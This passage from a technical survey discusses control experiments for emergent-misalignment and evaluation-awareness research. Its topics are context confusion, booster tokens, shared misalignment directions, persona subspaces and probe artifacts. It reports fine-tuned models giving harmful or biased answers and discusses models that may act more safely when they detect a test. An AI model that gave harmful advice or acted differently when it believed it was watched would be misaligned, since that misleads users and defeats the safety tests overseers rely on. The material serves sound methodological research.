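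An ordinary control training set keeps the surface fixed and changes the meaning, so the table also includes two comparisons that keep the meaning fixed and change the surface.

| Control | Surface features it matches | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | User prompts, programming language, general layout of answers | Code acts as a gate for harmful content; answers differ in length |
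| Insecure code for teaching | Answers, word for word | The model learned broad misalignment but shows it mainly after classroom wording |
| Popular tastes | Topics, situations, one-sentence answers | The cause is oddness, or something the model associates with it; format acts as a gate |
| Safe financial advice of equal length | Questions and approximate answer length | Shortening removed warnings; tone or vocabulary differs |
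| Same content in another format | None by design; the aim is to match content | Rewriting lost content; the model needs test questions in the training format |
| Placebo system prompt | Opening, ending and subject of the inoculation prompt | Particular words matter more than the meaning of the whole prompt |
| Irrelevant system prompt | A fixed text in training that is absent from the test | Meaning adds to the effect of conditionalization |
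| Paraphrased inoculation prompts | Position in the conversation, but not the exact wording | Varied wording weakens real inoculation as well as conditionalization |

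## Control questions: varying the evaluation instead of the training

Each control training set requires training at least one more model. Changing the questions instead takes less compute, because the trained model can be reused. Since the same weights produce every answer, variation between training runs can't explain a difference between the model's results on two sets of questions.

A control question keeps the surface features suspected of causing the result, such as certain words or a layout, but is about something the claimed cause should not affect. A reworded question removes those features without changing the meaning.

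### Why a study needs both kinds of question

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on good advice about keeping research data. One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals or preserve them for later analysis, and the answer is to preserve them. After training, the models also more often recommended keeping private data, such as audio recordings from people's homes.

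To check whether the words caused this, a researcher could ask a reworded question about household recordings that avoids "preserve", "background signals" and "later analysis". A control question might instead ask whether to throw out home-canned beans from a bulging jar or preserve them for later. Eating the beans could cause botulism, so a model would give a dangerous answer if it had learned to favour "preserve" wherever the word occurs, but not if it had only learned to keep data.

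| What the training changed | Harmful answers to the reworded question | Harmful answers to the control question |
|---|---|---|
| The response to certain words | No increase | Increase |
| A behaviour tied to the meaning | Increase | No increase |
| A behaviour that needs both the meaning and the words (gating) | No increase | No increase |
| The quality of all answers | Increase | Increase |

An increase on the reworded question is consistent with two of these explanations, and so is the lack of an increase on the control question. Only the two results together suggest that the behaviour depends on the question's meaning.

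The beans question meets both conditions for a negative control. Data retention has nothing to do with beans, and a word-triggered habit could still show up in the answer. Such questions are harder to find when the claim is broad. If training is supposed to have made a model malicious in general, the claim also predicts bad advice about beans. The researcher then needs a question whose answer malice wouldn't affect, and most such questions leave no room for a harmful answer.

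*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced an early test of this kind, HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models judge by meaning or by word overlap. When overlap suggested the wrong answer, models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

### Harmless training data, harmful answers

Bakman and colleagues use the term "context confusion" for a model's carrying a behaviour from a context where it is appropriate to one where it is harmful. They studied three pairs of contexts:

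- **Gender equality:** the training data select animals by sex, as breeders do, and the test questions concern fairness between people, for example at work.
- **Privacy:** the training data recommend keeping or sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions concern personal data, such as those a mobile app collects.
- **Physical safety:** the training data describe risky or violent acts where they are normal, such as animals leaping from cliffs or boxers fighting, and the test questions ask how to keep people safe.

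For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the training answers that a judge model flagged as misaligned, generally under 1%. They then fine-tuned four small open models. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching data, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
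|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Many of these answers are out of place but not malicious. One fine-tuned model, asked what safeguards a mentorship programme needs against discrimination, replied that sex should affect eligibility only where it matters for things like "reproductive status" or "safe pairing". The judge gave this answer 75 out of 100 for misalignment, just above the threshold of 70. Moving the threshold between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the overall pattern.

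### The other domains as control questions

Bakman and colleagues also tested every model on the two domains it had not been trained for, and these tests can serve as control outcomes. There is no reason to expect a habit of keeping research data to produce sexist answers, so if training on the research data had made a model sexist, the cause would be something more general than context confusion.

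The controls nearly pass on gender equality. After training on either of the other two datasets, the models gave misaligned answers 0.9% to 5.3% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% before training and at least 29.2% after training on animal breeding.

The privacy results are less clear. Misalignment rose in all eight comparisons, usually by a few points, but training Llama-3.2-3B on the physical-safety data raised it from 2.4% to 13.0%. Bakman and colleagues note this exception and point out that 13.0% is still far below the 31.2% that followed training on research data. If training on any of these datasets would have added about 10.6 points, only 18.2 points of the 28.8-point increase are specific to the research data, assuming the two effects add.

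One possible reason for the general increase is the style of the answers. In the published examples, the original models write long lists that mention consent, regulations and other precautions, while the training answers are short paragraphs that tell the user what to do. A model that has learned to be brief may leave out the privacy warnings whatever the subject of its training data. Training a model on short, blunt answers about gardening would be a good control for this.

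The physical-safety results don't fit that explanation well, because training on unrelated data improved the Llama models' answers to the safety questions. Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to 20.9% of these questions before training, 11.7% after training on the gender data, 10.4% after the privacy data, and 27.2% after the physical-safety data. The last rate is 6.3 points higher than the original model's, but about 16 points higher than the rates for the models trained on other subjects. The original model may therefore be the wrong baseline, since it has had no fine-tuning of this kind.

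These controls test for only some surface features. All three training sets have the same origin, a similar question-and-answer layout and a similar style, so a harmful effect of any of those should have appeared across domains. But questions about workplace fairness don't share the vocabulary of the research data, so they would not have revealed a habit triggered by words like "preserve". Ruling out such a habit requires either questions like the one about beans or rewording.

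### Booster tokens and three kinds of paraphrase

Rewording was especially necessary here because the researchers had made the test questions resemble the training questions. For example, the test question about the mentorship programme corresponds to a training question about a breeding coordinator. Both describe a coordinator who matches, defers or removes candidates, and both mention records of sex or gender, kinship, and seasonal readiness or availability.

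Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase the test questions in three ways, each time preserving the goal, intent and constraints. One version was to differ as much as possible from the original in wording. The other two depended on what the researchers call booster tokens, the words in a question that do most to bring out the trained behaviour. They found these in three steps:

1. They listed tokens that were common both in the training answers and in the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers.
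2. They masked each token of a question in turn and measured how much the probability of the listed answer tokens changed.
3. They ignored function words such as "is" and "at", and kept the 20 question tokens with the largest effect.

One set of paraphrases had to avoid all the booster tokens, and another had to keep any that were in the original.

On the privacy questions, ordinary paraphrasing lowered the misalignment rate in all four models, and more so in the two Llama models. Paraphrasing that avoided the booster tokens lowered it by about as much or slightly more, but the rates stayed well above those of the original models. Paraphrasing that kept the booster tokens generally brought the rate closer to its level on the unchanged questions. On the gender equality questions, paraphrasing had a large effect on the Qwen models and a smaller, less consistent effect on the Llama models. On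 the physical safety questions, it made little consistent difference.

The most informative comparison is between paraphrases with and without booster tokens, because the paraphraser rewrote the question in both cases. Comparing a paraphrase only with the original mixes the effect of losing particular words with the effect of rewriting in general, and Li and colleagues found that even paraphrases and a few random extra tokens can shift misalignment scores. So these particular words seem to contribute to the effect on privacy, but they don't account for all of it.

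The method for finding booster tokens can miss some. If a question contains both "preserve" and "archive" and either is enough to trigger the behaviour, masking one changes little, so neither looks important. The researchers also confirmed that the paraphrases shared fewer words with the training data, but they compared each paraphrase only with its paired training question. A paraphrase could have moved closer to one of the other 999.

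A more serious limitation is that paraphrases can keep the structure of a sentence. "Should a company do X, or would Y protect people better?" is still a choice between two courses of action if X and Y are reworded. Bakman and colleagues suggest that shared structure leads the model to process the two kinds of question alike. The paraphrase tests are therefore evidence that shared words aren't the whole explanation, but they aren't evidence against resemblance in general. A stronger test would put the same dilemma into a very different kind of text, such as a customer's rambling complaint or a half-finished company policy.

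### A control for resemblance in real training data

The researchers also looked for context confusion in Dolly, a public dataset for training assistants to follow instructions. They selected 391 examples in which the answer chooses between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. For each example, they wrote a matching test question, such as which applicants to avoid if one doesn't want to hire an unreliable employee, with "older applicant" and "immigrant applicant" among the options. Training on the selected examples raised misalignment on these questions more than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

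That comparison is flawed because the test questions resembled the selected examples and not the random ones. So the researchers drew ten random sets of 391 examples and wrote new test questions for each set in the same way as before, so that each model was tested on questions resembling its own training data. Misalignment still rose much less for the random sets than for the selected examples, which suggests that what the examples teach matters, and not only how closely the test questions resemble them.

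However, the random sets may have produced easier questions. An example that asks the model to choose among options is easy to turn into a question about choosing among groups of people. A question about the height of a mountain is harder to convert, and the resulting question may give the model few ways to answer unfairly.

### Topic and task

In the context-confusion experiments, the test questions differed from the training data in topic but often asked for a similar kind of answer. Askin and colleagues varied topic and task separately in a grid of 12 combinations and found that misalignment depended more on the task than on the topic. They trained on 4,100 harmful answers from each combination and found the same pattern in three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

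The training task also affected the overall rate of misalignment. In OLMo-3-7B, the average across all test prompts ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. By topic, it ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

Askin and colleagues report exact rates for some of the combinations in a related experiment. They trained fresh copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the students, to imitate the token probabilities of misaligned teachers on unrelated prompts, after a judge model had removed any harmful answers. The students' misalignment followed the teacher's task more than its topic, as in the models trained directly on harmful answers.

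| Teacher's harmful training data | Student on medical advice | On finance advice | On medical summaries | On finance critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 85.8% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 42.2% |
| Medical summaries | 26.2% | 18.8% | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| Finance critiques | 31.3% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

With the medical-advice teacher, misalignment was 63.5% when the evaluation kept the task but changed the topic, and only 18.0% when it kept the topic but changed the task to summaries. Part of that gap arises because a summary leaves less room for harm than advice does. Comparing teachers on the same prompts avoids this problem. On medical summaries, the summary teacher's student reached 30.8%, against 18.0% for the advice teacher's student, even though the advice teacher's student was more misaligned on everything else.

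The rule has exceptions. The student of the finance-critique teacher reached 31.0% misalignment on medical summaries, although its teacher's data shared neither topic nor task with them. A Qwen3-14B student whose teacher had learned harmful medical tutoring was more misaligned on medical advice (74.8%) than on finance tutoring (45.2%). Askin and colleagues had noticed that misalignment passes easily between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

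### Whether a task is surface or content

The four tasks differ in layout as well as purpose. Advice prompts describe a personal situation and ask what to do, and tutoring prompts ask for an explanation. Critique prompts include something to evaluate, such as a draft message, and summary prompts include a passage of three to six sentences in quotation marks. The harm also differs, since bad advice recommends a dangerous action and a bad summary leaves out the warnings in the passage.

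Under the rewriting test, the purpose of a request is content, while the quotation marks and pasted passage are surface. If the misalignment depended on pasted text, it should have spread easily from training on summaries to critiques, which also contain pasted text. In the table, the summary teacher's student reached only 6.5% on finance critiques, while the advice teacher's student reached 42.2%. This is weak evidence, since the summary teacher's student was less misaligned in general and the topic also changed. A better test would vary task and layout independently, for example by asking for a summary of a situation that the user describes in their own words.

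Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the grid well. Medical advice and a medical summary share many specialist words, while medical and financial advice share few, so if vocabulary were the cause, misalignment should follow the topic. But short phrases such as "should I" are tied to the task and could have some influence.

Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, where they could define domain and task exactly. A domain determines which items can occur and in what order. A task is a rule for picking the answer, such as picking an item that occurs only once in the sequence. Each rule has an alternative version that the researchers arbitrarily call misaligned. For this rule, the alternative is picking a repeated item. After training on the misaligned version in one domain, the model gave the misaligned answer 84 to 93 percentage points more often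 in all five domains, including one with almost no similarity to the training domain.

Every prompt in this language begins with tokens that identify the task. Recognizing that label could explain how the model carried the behaviour from one domain to another, but not why misaligned answers also rose by 59 to 78 points on a task with a different label, where the rule picks the most or least frequent item. Both rules depend on how often items occur. A shared need to count is not enough to explain the increase, because it was close to zero for another rule that involves counting, about which item makes up the majority of the sequence.

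If transfer in natural language works similarly, the deep cause may be narrower than a general trait of harmfulness but broader than a set of phrases. For instance, a model might learn to confidently recommend risky actions whenever someone asks what to do. This would be a property of the content, but a developer who tested the model only by asking for summaries could easily miss it.

### Adding the training format to the test questions

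Researchers can also add surface features of the training data to the test questions instead of removing them. Betley and colleagues framed the questions as coding tasks, and Dubiński and colleagues report that this raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%. The coding format asks for nothing harmful, so the additional 45 points reflect how the questions looked. The other 20% appeared without that format, so neither surface similarity nor a deeper cause is enough to explain this model's results.

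Betley and colleagues also trained models on sequences of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) includes these "superstitious numbers" among the kinds of training data that can lead to emergent misalignment. Format mattered even more here, since the misalignment appeared when the test questions resembled the training prompts in form. Dubiński and colleagues count this as an early case of conditional misalignment. A list of numbers shares no subject with a question about ruling the world, so resemblance again explains when the model misbehaved but not what it said.

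A question's subject can also act as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers then wrote a sea-themed version of each of the eight standard questions. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard versions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". Fishing is part of a question's content, by the rewriting test, but it has no bearing on whether harming the user is acceptable.

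Dubiński and colleagues also tried prompts that reuse the training prompt's words but reverse its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The test question asked for the model's name and included a formatting instruction from those 90 examples. Most of the trained models almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced that answer at substantial rates, although a model that followed the prompt's meaning should have been less likely to take on a persona.

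Results varied greatly between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. When the researchers trained with a different system prompt, about answering the way a well-known 20th-century person might have, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. Testing one reversed prompt on one trained model could therefore have supported either conclusion.

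## Whether a shared internal direction shows a deep cause

With control training sets and control questions, researchers judge a model by its answers, but two models can give similar answers for different reasons. Many researchers therefore look for the reason in the activations. They might fine-tune one model on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, then find the activation direction associated with misaligned answers in each model. If the two directions are almost the same, and removing the direction stops the misbehaviour in both models, they conclude that a common representation explains why the misbehaviour spread beyond the topic of the training data.

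A shared internal direction could come from surface similarity rather than a deep cause. Activations carry information about wording and layout as well as meaning, so two training sets with the same layout could produce the same direction because of the layout. How strongly a shared direction supports a deep cause depends on what else the training sets had in common and on which texts the researchers used to find the direction.

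### Directions shared by advice-trained models

Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting averages:

v = (average activation over misaligned answers) − (average activation over aligned answers).

To remove the direction, which they call ablating it, they subtract from each activation h its component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the best-known case for a shared direction, using versions of one model fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the directions from different versions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 of zero.

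Ablating one version's direction at every layer reduced that version's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at a single layer reduced the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other versions trained on different data with different fine-tuning set-ups.

These results are hard to explain if each dataset taught a separate habit, but they don't require the directions to be identical. Suppose misalignment lies along a unit vector v, and we ablate a direction whose cosine with v is c. The part of v that remains has length √(1 − c²). For c = 0.8 that is 0.6, and a shift 60% as large may be too small to push many answers past the judge's threshold.

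In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also share components. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance. When they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model, the misalignment rate fell.

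| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The agreement about heads is weaker evidence of a deep cause than it seems. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical version had written, and all three versions began as the same network. Their directions would therefore tend to agree even if the versions had learned different things. The replacement experiment avoids this problem because it measures new answers, but it used only nine questions.

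The experiment also included a control model trained on good medical advice. Replacing the same heads in this model as in the model trained on harmful medical advice hardly changed its preference between fixed aligned and misaligned answers. So these heads probably do more than carry the format of medical advice. But all the harmful training sets were also advice, so the experiment can't show whether the heads would matter after training on harmful data in another format.

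### Advice and code

Li and colleagues made that comparison for directions extracted from versions of two larger models, Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B, including some trained on code. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Formats | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | Same | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | Different | −0.04 |
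| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | Different | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | Similar | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, medical advice rewritten as code | Different | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes rewritten as code | Different | −0.12 |

The Qwen rows come close to a crossed design. The cosine is 0.80 when the subject changes but the format stays conversational, 0.46 when the format changes but the subject stays the same, and −0.12 when both change. Format seems to matter more than subject, but subject also matters. The 0.46 is some evidence that part of what the model learned from the medical data survives a change of format, though that part could as easily be medical vocabulary as harm.

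Sampling noise could account for some of the differences. Models trained on rewritten data gave fewer misaligned answers, so their averages may come from fewer examples. The observed cosine between two estimated directions is roughly the true cosine times √(r₁r₂), where r₁ is the cosine between two independent estimates of the first direction and r₂ is the same for the second. Moderate noise could reduce a cosine of 0.80 to 0.46. It could reduce 0.77 to −0.04 only if the estimates were almost pure noise, which the ablation results make unlikely.

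For that experiment, Li and colleagues used the Olmo version trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%.

Because the code and medical directions have a cosine of −0.04, ablating the code direction leaves more than 99% of the medical direction in place. If the medical version had made no use of the code direction, the rate should have stayed near 4.48%. The rise suggests that it did use that direction, perhaps to hold back misaligned answers. But the rate counts only answers that are both misaligned and coherent, so it would also rise if the ablation merely made more of the misaligned answers coherent. Ablating a random direction of the same kind would help show whether the rise is specific to the code direction.

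These results refute the claim that all emergently misaligned models share one direction, whose removal would correct the misalignment in any of them. The results are consistent with a narrower claim, that models trained on conversational advice share a direction. They also don't show that advice-trained and code-trained models have nothing in common, because two directions at right angles can lie in the same plane, and a trait that occupies several dimensions could appear as a different direction in each model. Testing for this kind of overlap requires comparing whole subspaces.

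### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf compared subspaces extracted from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote answers in four domains, including medicine and code. It then processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so its wording could not explain any difference in the activations. Nadaf used these differences to compute a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each domain.

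The average squared cosine between the subspaces of two domains was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The code subspace overlapped with those of the other domains almost as much as they overlapped with each other. This supports the idea that the original model represents recklessness similarly in advice and in code.

But agreement across domains doesn't show a deep cause, because surface features can produce it too. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with formal and casual style, which is a surface feature and much the same in medicine as in programming, the subspaces agreed even more (0.801). The overlap between the shared persona and style subspaces is more useful evidence. It was only 0.182, so most of the persona subspace represents something other than style.

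Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The first result is limited evidence about transfer because the bad advice in the training domain also disappeared, falling from about 90% to zero. A model that hasn't learned a narrow lesson has nothing to generalize, and Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. A similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf summarizes, is more informative because the model kept the narrow coding skill it was learning. Ablating a persona direction during training reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%,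 compared with 4.4% for a random direction, though all of these rates are low.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues remains open because the misaligned models in Nadaf's removal experiment had been trained on advice. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, there was hardly any emergent misalignment to explain. Only 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, no more than after training on the educational version of the code.

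Ablation can also mislead researchers about what a model has lost. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to clear the persona subspace, then extracted the subspace again and found about 97% of it back inside the cleared region. Bringing the misalignment back took no larger a push along that subspace than it had before the edit. A sensible precaution in any such experiment is to look for the property again with a newly trained probe before concluding that it is gone.

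### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

The influence of format is easier to study where no fine-tuning is needed, as with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). If a model behaves better when it detects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Researchers look for this ability by training probes to separate the activations produced by test prompts from those produced by ordinary ones.

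Test prompts often come from benchmarks, with numbered options or a fixed layout, while ordinary prompts are conversational. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to separate a prompt's format from whether it was a test. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from three standard sets of exam-style questions. The ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

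All activations came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT prompts. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluations.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on crossed data |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
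| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognize benchmark format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two groups of training prompts, so length was not the cause. Rewriting ordinary prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the fixed layout seems to have mattered more than the tone.

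Small mistakes in the rewriting can distort such a test. At first, some of the rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, and the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 94%. Leaving them in would have made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Both groups of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and neither group of evaluation prompts did, so the probe could succeed by detecting what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines of dialogues, which don't test anything by themselves, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluations, possibly because it detected the dataset. Testing the probe on ordinary prompts and casually worded tests from other sources would better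 show whether it detects evaluations or datasets.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used the same prompts to examine models' answers when asked to classify a conversation. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format.

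The dependence on format therefore extends beyond probes and beyond one model. Nayan and colleagues also found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. The activations evidently still contained information that distinguished the two classes, but a high score doesn't show whether that information reflected the prompt's purpose or its origin.

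### Matched pairs of prompts

Another way to keep surface features out of a direction is to compute it from pairs of nearly identical prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. The direction is the difference in activations between the two prompts, averaged over the pairs.

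The test covered six models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the direction separated real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Random directions did worse. Because MASK questions were not used to compute the direction, this result is better evidence of a general representation than the success of a probe trained on one benchmark and tested on other questions from it.

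The matched pairs controlled for differences between the texts used to find the direction, but the test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such differences. This is plausible, but words like "evaluator" and "benchmark" may shift a model's activations towards those for formal, exam-like text in general. The direction would then separate MASK from casual conversation by style. Devbunova's rewritten deployment prompts would be a good test of this direction, because they are ordinary requests in the format of an exam.

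Heidari and colleagues found that steering activations towards the evaluation side caused four models to remark more often that someone was testing them, with average rises of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, though, a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted whether the model would make such a remark. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions. A direction can therefore influence what a model says under strong steering but explain little of what it says without steering. The same caution applies to steering experiments on emergent misalignment.

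### One concept, 36 framings

Even with matched pairs, researchers have to choose how to word the statement that a task is a test. Noël (2026) measured how much that choice matters in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical in every framing, so the directions could differ only because of the framing.

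For each direction, Noël calculated the score that researchers in this field report, the largest value over all layers ℓ of

|AUROCℓ − 0.5|.

Two earlier studies that used such scores reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël could reproduce both conclusions by changing the framing. Across four versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings, −0.02 with a second and −0.82 with a third. These three pairs shared the same evaluation framing and differed only in how they presented ordinary use. Of all 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

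With only four models, correlations of both signs would probably turn up by chance. But the trends were not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël calculated them separately on two halves of the prompts, the results largely agreed (a reliability of 0.874). Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. So a trend with size can be repeatable within each framing and still differ between framings.

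The directions also differed between framings. Two directions computed with the same framings from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two computed with different framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked a direction only by resampling the tasks would think it almost perfectly stable.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was shared by all 36, while 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Averaging over many framings should therefore bring a direction closer to what the framings share. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine framings, generously assuming that models really differ as much as their published scores suggest. Adding more tasks under a single framing would barely help.

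The directions found in misaligned models can be similar partly because they were constructed in the same way. Comparing a cosine of 0.8 with 0.014, the chance level for random directions, doesn't account for this. Nadaf built a better baseline for three advice-trained models from random weight changes of similar size and form. Similarity calculated in the same way was 0.11 for the random changes and 0.90 for the real models, so the method alone doesn't explain the high similarity between the advice-trained models. This baseline can't show whether they share a direction because of harm or because all three were trained on advice. A model trained on harmless advice would be the right comparison for that.

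### Control tasks and content-free directions

Noël also asked how high a direction would score if it carried no information about evaluation. The idea goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a powerful probe might learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the activations. As a check, they gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the activations should contain no ready-made answer, and a probe that does well must have memorized the labels. The quantity of interest is

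selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%. Its selectivity is the difference, 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about what the model represents. It would be much stronger evidence if the accuracy on random labels were only 60%. The probes in *Refit the Probe* clearly passed a similar check. When the researchers shuffled the labels for a task about whether a count is odd or even, control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

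Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that identifies parts of speech by prompting a model scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This small gap made it the least selective method tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers attributed the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot help predict random labels. But activations identify individual words very well, which makes it easy to look up the label assigned to each one.

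Control tasks also test whether a probe has learned something that the activations don't represent, which isn't the question in a generalization study. Devbunova's standard probe would almost certainly pass, since the activations do represent benchmark format and no probe could predict shuffled labels on new prompts. The error was in the name given to the property, and selectivity can't detect that.

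Noël's version comes closer, because it applies the control to the whole procedure, including the test prompts. One of the earlier studies had computed its direction from 204 pairs of activations, aᵢ and bᵢ. Noël randomly reversed some of the pairs:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

A direction computed with random signs uses the same prompts and method as the real one, but the random signs remove the consistent difference between evaluation and deployment. On the four Qwen2.5 models, with two prompt formats, these random-sign directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. In two of the eight cases, they scored higher than the real direction.

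This is partly because the score uses the best layer and ignores the sign, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well. The test prompts are also easy to separate. A simple classifier that used only the word counts of each prompt distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. Any direction that happens to be related to words that differ between the classes will score above zero.

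A high content-free score means that most of the published number would have appeared anyway, so only the excess counts as evidence. It doesn't show that the models lack evaluation awareness, and Noël doesn't claim that it does. Whether a model's excess cleared Noël's threshold depended on the prompt formatting. Three of the four models cleared it under one format, and none did so under both.

### When two labels never disagree

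In Devbunova's standard training data, every evaluation prompt was in benchmark format and every deployment prompt was casual, so no amount of it could show whether a probe had learned to detect evaluation or format. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. An ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model is supposed to give the ally the true bit and the rival the opposite.

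| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

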